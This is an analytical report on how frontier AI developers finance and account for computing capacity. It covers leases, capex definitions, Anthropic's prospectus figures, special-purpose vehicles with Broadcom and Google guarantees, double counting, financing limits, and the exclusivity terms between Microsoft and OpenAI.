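The two kinds of lease also affect profits differently. A developer reports an operating lease as a single running expense, usually the same each year. With a finance lease, it reports the falling value of the machines as one expense and the interest as another, and the interest is usually subtracted after operating profit is calculated. An analyst who adds up only operating costs will therefore miss the interest on finance leases.

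Capex is harder to compare because the large technology companies define it differently. Microsoft includes the full value of a finance lease when the lease begins. For the quarter that ended in September 2025, it reported capex of $34.9 billion, of which $11.1 billion was finance leases, mostly for large data-centre sites. It spent $19.4 billion in cash on property and equipment. Meta includes the principal on finance leases as it repays it. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, normally report only the cash they spend on property and equipment, which excludes finance leases. A $10 billion finance lease would add $10 billion to Microsoft's capex at once and the same amount to Meta's over several years, but nothing to Amazon's or Alphabet's.

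None of these definitions includes leases that have not begun. At the end of November 2025, Oracle had signed $248 billion of such leases, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity. Capex can therefore understate what a supplier has promised to pay for its customers' clusters, just as it can understate a developer's commitments.

### Anthropic's accounts at June 30, 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, gives capex of $482 million for the first half of 2026, counting only cash spending. It also shows how much computing falls into the other categories. Global Data Center Hub reports that leases signed but not yet begun rose from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion on June 30. Over the same six months, fixed or minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion.

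The $321.4 billion covers many years of rent and the $482 million covers six months of purchases, so their ratio of 667 overstates the difference in yearly spending. Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom, a chip company that works with Google on TPUs, run for five years, while some of its power and building contracts run for 20. The rent would average $64 billion a year if all the leases lasted five years, or $16 billion if they all lasted 20. These amounts are 67 and 17 times Anthropic's yearly capex at the rate of early 2026.

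The leases and purchase commitments add up to $587 billion, but that total is too high because the measures in the prospectus overlap, according to Global Data Center Hub. In a press account, Forlini dates a $417 billion set of contracts to December 31, 2025, but by Global Data Center Hub's figures, Anthropic's leases and purchase commitments came to at most $105 billion on that date. The $417 billion probably includes contracts that Anthropic signed during 2026.

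The two categories also carry different risks. Anthropic must pay for the capacity it has committed to buy from Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses it, but only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If a supplier is a year late, the commitment stays in the notes to the financial statements, but Anthropic neither receives the capacity nor pays for it during that year.

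The same type of chip can be leased or used through a cloud service. Anthropic gets Google's TPUs both through Google's cloud, under a purchase commitment, and through leases of TPU racks, such as the one with AI XPV Platform. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three cloud companies' contracts alongside $161.2 billion of leases from Broadcom. An analyst who counted only leases, reasoning that only a lease gives control, would leave out the $269 billion, even though Anthropic can also train models on cloud capacity.

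Anthropic will not pay all of the Broadcom rent in cash when it falls due. An Anthropic subsidiary leases the equipment, and Anthropic can cover the quarterly fees by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). While it pays in notes, Anthropic can train on the chips without reporting capex or cash rent for them, although its debt grows.

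Running expenses are a better guide to the computing Anthropic had already received. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half went to serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving them at $2.4 billion, which would leave about $6.5 billion for research and training, more than thirteen times the company's capex. Kahn also gives a figure of $9.7 billion for research computing, which cannot be right if the total was $8.9 billion. That figure may be Anthropic's whole research and development expense, including salaries.

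A developer's long-term commitments and capital expenditure can both leave out computing bought on short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. This capacity cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. The $5.0 billion was more than half of what Anthropic had spent on all its computing in the previous six months, and someone who read only the June commitments might not have expected it.

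### Anthropic Direct

Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and places them in dedicated facilities run by partners. It commits to the building and its power supply first and chooses the chips later, whereas a cloud contract combines the two decisions. According to Global Data Center Hub, the prospectus describes the aim as securing capacity early "while deferring larger accelerator investments". Anthropic arranges for computing power 12 to 18 months before it becomes available and has underestimated its needs in the past. It runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so a building it leases now can hold whichever of them is the best buy when construction ends.

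The first facility under the programme opened in 2026. Anthropic called one part of this expansion, its planned data centres with Fluidstack in Texas and New York, a $50 billion investment, which suggests ownership. The sites were to open throughout 2026, yet Anthropic's total capex for the first half of that year was about 1% of $50 billion. Most of the investment must therefore consist of rent commitments and other companies' spending.

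In August 2026, the Australian financial group Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will develop and operate data centres and lease them to Anthropic. Funds managed by Macquarie will own the company together with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*, Anthropic will not own, build or fund the sites, although the partners will tailor each one to Anthropic's needs.

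Anthropic has leased about 401 megawatts in Hawesville, Kentucky, from TeraWulf for 20 years, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Unlike at Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack is the tenant, Anthropic holds this lease itself, so the lease will appear directly in its accounts. TeraWulf will hand over the space between late 2027 and early 2028. Until then, the lease belongs in a note to the accounts, and afterwards Anthropic will have to record an asset and a debt.

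Custom construction can bring a building onto the tenant's books sooner. Under ASC 842, a tenant that controls a building during construction has to account for it as an owner would. A tenant has control if, for example, it can take over the half-finished building at any time. AI developers that want to keep a site off their balance sheets therefore need contracts that leave this control with the landlord.

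Anthropic Direct should easily meet the three conditions for a lease, because the chips and buildings are identifiable and Anthropic alone decides what to run on them. As the programme grows, more of Anthropic's computing will appear on its balance sheet, even where it replaces cloud capacity of the same size. The company also expects more of its spending to be capex and lease obligations. A forecaster who extrapolates from the balance sheet or from this spending could mistake a change in the type of contract for growth in computing.

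Forlini puts the payments under a five-year lease for the programme at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. That is about $25 billion a year, compared with an annualized $17.8 billion for all of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026.

Even these totals leave out some of what Anthropic has agreed to pay. It will cover fuel bills at its gas-powered sites, with no upper limit. Lease debts generally exclude payments that depend on how much fuel a tenant uses, so a rise in gas prices could make training more expensive without adding to the reported debt. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a landlord's electricity contract, slightly more than its capex for the half-year, but it will owe nothing under the guarantee if the landlord pays its own bills.

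### Who owns the chips in Colossus?

Colossus 1 fits SpaceXAI's reputation for owning its computing power. xAI built the site in 2024 to train its AI model, Grok. It bought the chips, roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (Fortune, 2026), with money from investors and lenders.

In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that xAI was arranging up to $20 billion for a special purpose vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips for Colossus 2 and rent them to xAI for five years. In January 2026, the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led the financing for a first group of these machines. The vehicle, which the investment firm Valor manages, was buying $5.4 billion of equipment and leasing it to an xAI subsidiary.

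At Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt, a 946-megawatt site like Colossus 2 would cost about $33 billion, including the building. The equipment in Apollo's announcement would account for about 16% of that. If the vehicle spent the full $20 billion, its share would be about 60%, and SpaceXAI would own the building but lease most of the cluster by value. It seems more accurate to call Colossus 2 an owned site with partly leased chips than an owned cluster.

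SpaceX's reported capex on AI can therefore overstate or understate the computing power available to SpaceXAI. Cash capex leaves out chips that the vehicle buys, as long as the vehicle stays off SpaceX's books. It includes chips that Anthropic and Google now rent, as well as power plants that will outlast several generations of chips. To find out how much computing power SpaceXAI could use for a training run, an analyst would have to add the leased chips and subtract those that other developers use.

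Accounting rules can also treat a vehicle's chips as SpaceX's own. SpaceX would have to include all the vehicle's chips and debts in its accounts if it made the vehicle's most important decisions and stood to take a significant share of its losses or gains. Similarly, if a developer buys chips, sells them to a vehicle and immediately takes them back on a finance lease, ASC 842 treats the deal as a loan, so the chips stay on the developer's books even though the vehicle holds the title.

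### Control or legal title

If accountants can count a machine as a company's own when someone else has the title, a forecaster could do the same with a training budget. The argument for counting by control has four premises:

1. A training budget should show how large a run the developer could carry out.
2. To carry out a run, a developer needs to use enough suitable machines until the run ends, whoever owns them.
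3. A developer that controls machines under a long contract can use them in this way.
4. A developer that has the title to machines may be unable to use them.

If all four are true, control is a better basis for the count than legal title.

The first premise suits a count made for a forecaster or a regulator, but a lender needs to know who holds title to the machines, because that determines what it could seize after a default. The second is hard to dispute, since Anthropic became one of the leading developers while owning hardly any chips. Colossus 1 supports the fourth, because SpaceX holds title to the machines but SpaceXAI cannot train Grok on them while Anthropic rents the whole site.

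The third premise is the weakest, because control under ASC 842 differs from the control that a training run requires. A cloud contract that lets the supplier swap racks may fail the accounting test but provide a good cluster, while a lease of racks in five cities may pass despite being of little use for a single run. A count of training capacity could keep the conditions about economic benefits and the right to direct use, and replace the requirement of an identified asset with one that the supplier keep enough machines together.

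The developer's control of the machines also has to last for the whole training run. A 90-day notice period is shorter than the 100-day run in the earlier example, so a supplier could give notice on the first day and take the machines back before the model was finished. Even under a firmer contract, the supplier has some power because it physically holds the machines. Andrew Moore, who used to run Google's cloud AI business, told Fortune that whoever controls the data centre controls how people can apply AI, and that he expected the deal between Anthropic and SpaceX to cause stress on both sides.

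Another objection is that ownership has value beyond the use of the machines. An owner can rent out machines it does not need, sell them or borrow against them. A tenant usually needs the landlord's consent to sublet and cannot borrow against chips it does not own. For example, according to Fortune, demand for Grok had not filled Colossus 1, and SpaceX turned the surplus into part of a contract worth $1.25 billion a month. A tenant with the same surplus under a take-or-pay contract would have had to keep paying for it.

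An owner's ability to borrow against its machines matters less than it seems, because leasing can provide much of the benefit of a loan. Epoch AI found that lenders have committed $34.5 billion against the TPU racks that Anthropic leases, and Anthropic's rent repays them. Anthropic therefore did not have to find the purchase price itself. An owner that paid cash for the same racks and then borrowed against them would end up in a similar position, with machines to use and a fixed payment to make. Until it takes out that loan, the owner has more room to borrow, and an estimate of its future spending should allow for this.

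Resale is an advantage, but it affects the owner's finances more than the size of the training run it can carry out now. When SpaceX rents out a machine, it gets cash but can no longer use the machine itself. An analyst who counts Colossus 1 as capacity for Grok and Anthropic's rent as money for training Grok is counting the same machines twice.

The objection is stronger over a longer period. After five years, an owner still has its chips, and rents for older chips have recently held up well. A tenant whose lease has ended must return the machines or rent them again at the market price at that time.

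## Whose capital pays for leased clusters

When a developer leases its cluster, someone still has to raise the purchase price, which is around $46 billion for a gigawatt. Up to three parties can be involved. One advances the money before the machines are running, another repays it over the following years, and a third takes the loss if demand for AI disappoints and the payments stop. A student flat can divide these roles in the same way: a bank lends the landlord the price of the flat, the student's rent repays the loan, and the student's parents promise to cover the rent if the student cannot.

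### The loans behind Anthropic's TPUs

In the chip deal that Epoch AI traced in August 2026, investors advance the money, Anthropic repays it through rent, and Broadcom guarantees the payments. AI XPV Platform, the special purpose vehicle that owns the TPU racks, can borrow $34.5 billion because Anthropic has committed to renting them for five years. The vehicle buys the racks as they become ready. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the racks that secure it. They expect to have lent around $24 billion by summer 2027.

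The vehicle's owner is Atlas SP Partners, part of the investment firm Apollo. Atlas put in $0.8 billion of equity, according to 张 in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*, a Chinese press report on the deal. The legal owner of a gigawatt of chips has therefore supplied about 2% of the money. Atlas could still do well, because the rent should repay all the debt within five years. If the vehicle could then sell the racks for a tenth of their original price and keep the proceeds, Atlas would receive $3.5 billion.

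The lenders fall into three groups, called tranches, with different claims on the vehicle's money.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易* reports that banks bought A1 and that the buyers of A2 included Athene, Apollo's insurance business. Insurers like this kind of debt because its steady payments match what they will owe policyholders. If A1 pays about 5%, the average rate on the whole loan is 6%, and Anthropic would pay about $8 billion a year in equal monthly instalments, or $40 billion over five years.

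Apollo (2026) announced the deal in June without mentioning Broadcom's support, which Broadcom disclosed in a note to its quarterly accounts. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds of a sale go first to the senior lenders, A1 and A2, then to the B lenders, and finally to Atlas. Broadcom loses money in a sale only if the proceeds don't cover the senior debt, in which case it makes up the shortfall.

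Broadcom's exposure grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays. Its maximum is $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of debt Broadcom supports, presumably because Anthropic will have started repaying the first loans before the vehicle draws the last ones.

The B lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support to investors, because the A2 lenders are also first in line for repayment. On all $30 billion, the gap would come to about $2.2 billion of interest over the five years. This figure may understate how much the support matters to Anthropic. Investors lent $4.5 billion without it at 8.5%, but they might have wanted a much higher rate to lend $34.5 billion without the support, or refused to lend that much.

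According to 张, Broadcom had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash in May, and the rating agency S&P judged its promise of support mildly negative for its credit. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, had reportedly been wary of such guarantees as late as March.

### The loans behind the buildings

Separate lenders finance the buildings that house Anthropic's racks. Investors lent most of the $15.2 billion for the five Fluidstack sites before construction, against the rent they expected the finished buildings to earn.

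At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, which comes to about $250 million of interest a year. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf hands it over, under a ten-year lease that Fluidstack can extend twice, by five years each time. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, Fluidstack pays the project companies, and the project companies pay the lenders.

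Google's support for each building begins only when the lease starts. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf's commitment to fund the building's completion. After that, if Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either cover the missed rent and take over the lease or fund a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, TeraWulf gave Google rights to acquire its shares.

Google's support takes effect if Fluidstack defaults, so Google would owe nothing if Anthropic left and Fluidstack found another tenant. The interest rate is two percentage points higher than on the A2 chip loans, even though Google is one of the richest companies in the world. Epoch AI suggests that investors are charging for possible construction delays and for the conditions on Google's support. All the Lake Mariner debt has the same protection, so there is no unsupported tranche to compare it with to estimate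 what the protection is worth.

### Amazon, Oracle and the Ohio campus

A hyperscaler can pay for a cluster with cash from its other businesses, so Amazon did not need a separate financing vehicle or a guarantor for the chips at New Carlisle. Anthropic repays Amazon over time through a minimum commitment of $110.0 billion that runs to April 2036. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. If Anthropic went bankrupt, Amazon would lose the payments but keep the chips, which it could rent to others or use itself.

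Hyperscalers have started to borrow heavily too. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt*, reports that big technology companies paid for most AI construction from their own cash until 2025. That year, the five largest, including Oracle, took on $121 billion of new debt, up from an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years. However, lenders to Amazon have a claim on the whole company, so they need not judge whether Anthropic will still be paying in 2031.

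Oracle has less spare cash than Amazon and is building more for one customer. In early November 2026, it sold shares for about $9.9 billion and raised another $10.0 billion from notes paying 7.000% to 8.650% interest. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that Oracle said on November 20 it had secured all the funding it needed for its OpenAI contract.

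This $20 billion is a small part of the cost. At Bernstein's and Nvidia's figures of $35 billion to $50 billion or more per gigawatt, 4.5 gigawatts would cost at least $158 billion to $225 billion, including the buildings, many of which Oracle leases. Oracle expects credit from its suppliers, prepayments from customers and hardware supplied by customers to reduce the cash it has to provide. "Fully funded" therefore partly means that others will advance the money. Any prepayment from OpenAI is in effect a loan to Oracle, and Oracle is closer to a landlord for customers that bring their own chips.

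OpenAI's Ohio campus resembles Lake Mariner on a much larger scale. SB Energy will own and operate it, and OpenAI has leased it for 20 years. SB Energy also plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. Deutscher reports that Nvidia is supporting the first 4.25 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and could extend its support to the whole campus. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy can't find another tenant and has to sell the site, Nvidia will reportedly cover up to $105 billion of the loss in value.

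That limit works out to $25 billion per gigawatt for the first 4.25 gigawatts, more than twice JLL's average construction cost, but $10.5 billion per gigawatt for all ten. The two companies seem to have set it for the whole campus or included the power plant. Nvidia's motive is clear, because the site is expected to hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its chips. The lease appears to cover only the site, so someone will have to finance the chips separately.

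The table sets out the three roles in each deal.

| Deal | Who advances the money | Who repays it | Who bears the loss after a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's TPU racks | Banks, insurers and funds, plus a little from Atlas | Anthropic, through rent | Atlas, the B lenders and Broadcom |
| Lake Mariner | Project lenders and TeraWulf | Anthropic, through Fluidstack's rent | Google within the limits of its support, then TeraWulf and the lenders |
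| Amazon's New Carlisle campus | Amazon | Anthropic, through minimum payments | Amazon |
| Oracle's sites for OpenAI | Oracle's investors and suppliers, and OpenAI where it prepays | OpenAI, through its cloud contract | Oracle's shareholders, then its creditors |
| Ohio campus, without chips | SB Energy and its investors | OpenAI, through rent | Nvidia up to its limit, then SB Energy and its lenders |

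The last column applies only once the developer can no longer pay. In a milder slump, the developer would keep paying for machines it did not need, and its own shareholders would bear the loss.

Contracts that are easy to cancel shift that loss to the supplier much sooner. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion into 2029, have initial fixed periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find a new tenant for machines that had been earning it about $3.1 billion a month. A lender would probably not advance five years' worth of chip costs against such a contract.

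### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Several of the companies that Anthropic pays for computing also supply it with capital. In the spring of 2026, Google agreed to buy about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares and Amazon about $5.0 billion. Google offered up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in Anthropic's computing contracts. Amazon offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity.

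Suppose a cloud company buys $5 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends the $5 billion on that company's cloud service. The cloud company gets its cash back and reports $5 billion of revenue. If providing the service cost $3 billion, the cloud company has in effect bought $5 billion of shares for $3 billion of computing. The developer has trained its models without using any customer's money. An analyst who added the $5 billion investment to the $5 billion cloud contract would report $10 billion of support for AI, although the only resources used were $3 billion of chips, power and staff.

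Critics worry that such loops make demand look stronger than it is. Anthropic's suppliers have put in large sums, but these do not account for most of its demand. Google's 2026 share purchase and further offer total $30 billion, a quarter of the $121.3 billion minimum that Sean reports Anthropic owes Google. Amazon's total $20 billion, or 18% of the minimum Anthropic owes Amazon. These figures leave out the two companies' earlier financing of Anthropic, which began in 2023. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue from customers was almost twice its computing bill, although some of those customers, including Amazon and Google, were also its suppliers. A developer with little outside revenue would depend much more on its suppliers' money.

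Broadcom's financing loop is tighter because Anthropic can issue notes to Broadcom instead of paying rent in cash. According to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, these notes could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion TPU lease. Rijo found in the contract that they carry 9% interest, compounded quarterly, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years at 9% would grow to $1.56 billion.

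Broadcom can convert the notes into shares. Anthropic has also had to put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. A serious default could make much of the rent due at once and limit Anthropic's access to the notes when it most needed the money.

Supplier money can let a developer spend more on a training run, but some of it is tied to one company's machines. Broadcom's notes can pay only for Broadcom's equipment, and Amazon's further $15 billion arrives only as Anthropic takes up computing capacity under the two companies' agreements. The notes are better treated as a way of paying rent that an analyst has already counted than as an addition to the budget.

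### One cluster in several companies' figures

Long chains of suppliers can also lead to the same spending being counted more than once, even when no supplier invests in the developer. Suppose a neocloud spends $10 billion on chips and rents them to a hyperscaler for $15 billion over five years. The hyperscaler then sells the capacity to a developer for $18 billion. The neocloud correctly reports $10 billion of capex, the hyperscaler $15 billion of lease payments and the developer an $18 billion commitment. These add up to $43 billion for a single cluster that cost $10 billion. The developer's cost is $18 billion, or $3.6 billion a year, which already includes the other two amounts.

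Anthropic's TPU deal can produce an even larger error. Adding the $34.5 billion in loans, Broadcom's $29 billion exposure and roughly $40 billion in rent gives more than $100 billion for about $35 billion of racks. This mistake is easy to make from company reports because, as Cape Fear Advisors found, information about the vehicle's debt is spread across the filings of four companies other than Anthropic.

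Totals for a single developer can also mix minimum and maximum commitments. Kahn reports that Anthropic has pledged "at least $389.9 billion" to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. That figure equals the minimum payments to the three cloud companies in the original prospectus plus the $120.5 billion maximum for SpaceX. Anthropic can cancel the SpaceX agreements in 2027, so the true minimum for the four is much lower.

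To avoid these errors, an analyst can count either the purchase price of the machines or the developer's payments for a given year, but not both. Guarantees and loans don't belong in either total, because a guarantee may never cost anything and a loan is just a way of funding the purchase.

### Is it the developer's spending or the supplier's?

If each cluster is counted only once, there is a strong case for counting a leased one as the developer's spending, because the developer's promise to pay persuades investors to lend. Nobody would have bought a gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic without its lease, and if all goes well, Anthropic's rent will repay the full purchase cost. The B lenders had no guarantee from Broadcom, so they relied on Anthropic's promise and the resale value of the racks. Anthropic also decides what the machines do.

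The supplier's claim rests on the risk it takes. Broadcom backs 87% of the chip loans, and its credit is why the senior lenders accepted less than 6% interest. They might have been unwilling to rely on Anthropic alone, which was losing money and had never issued a bond. Some of the risk also lies in the machines' remaining value, which belongs to the vehicle, or to Amazon where Amazon owns the chips. On this view, Anthropic is a tenant that relies on a stronger company's credit.

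A default halfway through the chip lease would test both views. If all the racks arrive together, Anthropic pays equal instalments at 6%, and the vehicle repays the three tranches at the same pace, then Anthropic will have paid $20 billion after 30 months. The vehicle will still owe $16.1 billion to the A1 and A2 lenders and $2.4 billion to the B lenders. The outcome then depends on the price of used TPU racks.

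| Sale price of the racks | Broadcom pays | B lenders lose | Atlas receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21.0 billion (60% of the original price) | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $15.6 billion (45%) | $0.5 billion | $2.4 billion | Nothing |
| $7.0 billion (20%) | $9.1 billion | $2.4 billion | Nothing |

The middle row uses Cottier and colleagues' assumption about how fast chips lose value. At that rate, Anthropic's payments and the racks together cover almost all the senior debt, so Broadcom's promise costs it little. Broadcom could also take over the lease and look for a new tenant. If the new tenant paid 80% of the old rent, Broadcom would lose about $4 billion over the remaining 30 months.

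The bottom row is more likely than it looks, because the reason for a default also affects the price of the racks. If Anthropic failed because a competitor had better models, that competitor might want a gigawatt of TPUs. If it failed because customers everywhere were buying less AI, the racks would come onto the market when few companies wanted them. The same default could also cause Fluidstack to miss its rent, so Google might have to support the buildings while Broadcom dealt with the racks inside them.

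The developer's claim is better for estimating how large a training run it could carry out. Until the default, Anthropic can train on the racks and Broadcom cannot. Afterwards, Anthropic has no capacity at these sites, however little the lenders lose. The machines survive, so the world's computing power does not fall. Broadcom has no frontier model to train and would presumably pass the racks on. Google does train frontier models, and if it took over a lease, it could use the building for its own TPUs.

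The supplier's role matters more when forecasting the next cluster. Whether Anthropic can lease another gigawatt on similar terms depends on its own revenue and on whether Broadcom, Google or a similar company will give another guarantee. A forecaster should therefore attribute existing capacity to the developer that uses it, but check the guarantors' finances before assuming that the developer's capacity will keep doubling.

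### Could the money run out?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing for frontier AI. Investors committed nearly $50 billion to a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. They arranged much of the money before that revenue rose to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Epoch AI argues that if lenders would support Anthropic at its earlier size, they should lend much more to a larger company. Successful repayments would also give later lenders a record to judge, which could make future deals larger and cheaper.

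The conclusion covers only the near term and relies mainly on one developer that was growing exceptionally fast. Deals that failed to attract lenders would be less visible, so a case study of a completed deal may give too favourable a picture. Some investors turned this deal down, according to 张. Some bidders could not see Anthropic's financial data before the company filed to go public, and the staged payments reduced the return on the money investors had set aside.

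Later events mostly support Epoch AI on the amount of money available. Nine days after its article appeared, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported that Broadcom was in talks with Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone to raise more than $60 billion for chips for Anthropic and others. Oracle found buyers for its $20 billion of shares and notes. In November, Anthropic set terms for a share offering of up to $64.35 billion and a separate $26 billion placement, according to EconoTimes. The two Anthropic deals would together cover about 15 months of its contractual payments at the current rate, without any money from customers.

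Interest rates are less encouraging. Oracle, a long-established company, had to offer up to 8.650% on its November notes, about the same as the unsupported lenders to Anthropic's chip vehicle received in June. The comparison is rough because Oracle's notes run for up to 20 years and the vehicle's loans for five. Investors were already growing nervous in the autumn of 2025, when the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default rose from about $44,000 to $104,000, based on the Deutsche Bank figures that Edwards quotes. For CoreWeave, it reached about $640,000.

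Higher interest rates add only modestly to a training budget. Raising the average rate on the TPU loans from 6% to 9% would increase Anthropic's rent from about $8.0 billion to $8.6 billion a year, or 7%. A developer would be harmed far more if lenders refused to lend at all.

Guarantees for loans may become scarce before the loans themselves do. Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom want their platform to support more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost about $700 billion, and Broadcom's exposure would be about $580 billion if it gave the same support each time. Broadcom generated $10.5 billion of cash from operations in the quarter to May 3, 2026. At that rate, it would take almost 14 years to generate $580 billion. Its exposure would never reach that total, because tenants would repay the early loans before the last ones began.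 Broadcom also expects its yearly revenue from AI chips to double to $230 billion in fiscal 2028. Even so, it could hardly support the whole programme as generously as the first gigawatt, and lenders would have to rely more on the developers.

That would make the developers' own customers more important. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. This was slightly less than the $70.7 billion it had to pay for purchases and leases over the following twelve months. The gap may not be serious, since revenue had been growing quickly. But as of June, customers had firmly committed to only about $10.8 billion of future spending, and about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth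 forecasts, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand fell short.

Epoch AI's conclusion therefore seems right for clusters that developers will start using in 2027, because lenders have already committed the money for many of them. For 2028 and later, the conclusion depends on revenue that customers have not yet promised and guarantees that suppliers have not yet given, and a fall in demand would reduce both at once.

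## Exclusive supply and exclusive use

A developer can train on a cluster only if its contracts allow it, even when investors have paid for the cluster. Three kinds of contract right affect this access. Exclusive supply requires the developer to buy its computing from one supplier, or at least to offer that supplier its business first. Exclusive use requires the supplier to reserve certain machines for one developer. A termination right lets one or both companies end the arrangement early.

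These rights do not have to go together. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier for more than five years but also rented machines to thousands of other customers. Anthropic has all of Colossus 1 to itself, but SpaceX will soon be able to take it back on 90 days' notice.

### From sole supplier to primary partner

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. When the companies extended the partnership in January 2023, the exclusivity covered research as well as products, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to train a model anywhere else. Microsoft sometimes agreed, as in June 2024, when it arranged for OpenAI to use extra capacity in Oracle's data centres as an extension of Azure.

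In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. If Oracle offered OpenAI a gigawatt for $13.3 billion a year, for example, OpenAI would have to take the offer to Microsoft, which could supply the gigawatt itself or let Oracle have the contract. OpenAI would get a gigawatt in both cases, so the right restricts its choice of supplier more than the amount it can buy. The right can still cause delays, and a rival that expects Microsoft to match its price may not make an offer. The companies have not published the exact procedure.

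Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". OpenAI announced its Stargate programme on the same day.

The right of first refusal lasted about nine months and seems to have blocked very little. While it was in force, OpenAI signed three contracts with CoreWeave, a cloud deal with Google and the $300 billion contract with Oracle. Microsoft presumably declined these deals or waived its right, unless some of them fell under the permission to build.

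OpenAI (2025) announced in October that the right had ended and that it would buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft thus traded a claim on OpenAI's future business for a commitment to buy a fixed amount. OpenAI did not say how many years the commitment covers. At the price in Oracle's contract, $250 billion would pay for about 19 gigawatt-years, or 3 gigawatts for a little over six years.

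The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology for this before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to computing limits far above what leading models then used. Microsoft therefore had a reason to keep more of its accelerators for itself at the same time as OpenAI became free to get computing power from other suppliers.

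The two companies amended the agreement again in April 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, but Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, with the total capped. Because of these payments and its stake in OpenAI, which was about 27% in October 2025, Microsoft gains even from a model that OpenAI trains on Oracle's machines. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue, which weakens the case for counting the machines that run OpenAI's models for Azure customers as OpenAI's.

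### Where OpenAI can train and where it can sell

Some of these terms restricted where OpenAI could train its models, and others where it could sell access to them. Many of the sales restrictions concerned the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

| Period | New capacity for training | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to January 2025 | Azure, unless Microsoft agreed to an exception | Azure |
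| January to October 2025 | Any supplier, if Microsoft declined first; OpenAI could also build its own | API only on Azure |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | Any supplier | API only on Azure, except for US national security customers; other products on any cloud |
| Since April 2026 | Any supplier | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |

In 2025, OpenAI could already train on machines from CoreWeave and others, although its API customers still had to use Azure. An analyst who read the API terms as a limit on training would have underestimated the computing power available to OpenAI for training.

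The sales restrictions may have left more outside capacity for training. If OpenAI rented a gigawatt from another cloud company in early 2026, it could not use those machines for the API, so fewer other uses competed with research and training. Since April, OpenAI has been able to use the same gigawatt for any of its products. The change did not reduce the largest training run OpenAI could do, but it gave OpenAI more ways to earn money from the machines instead of using them for training.

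### OpenAI's contracts with other suppliers

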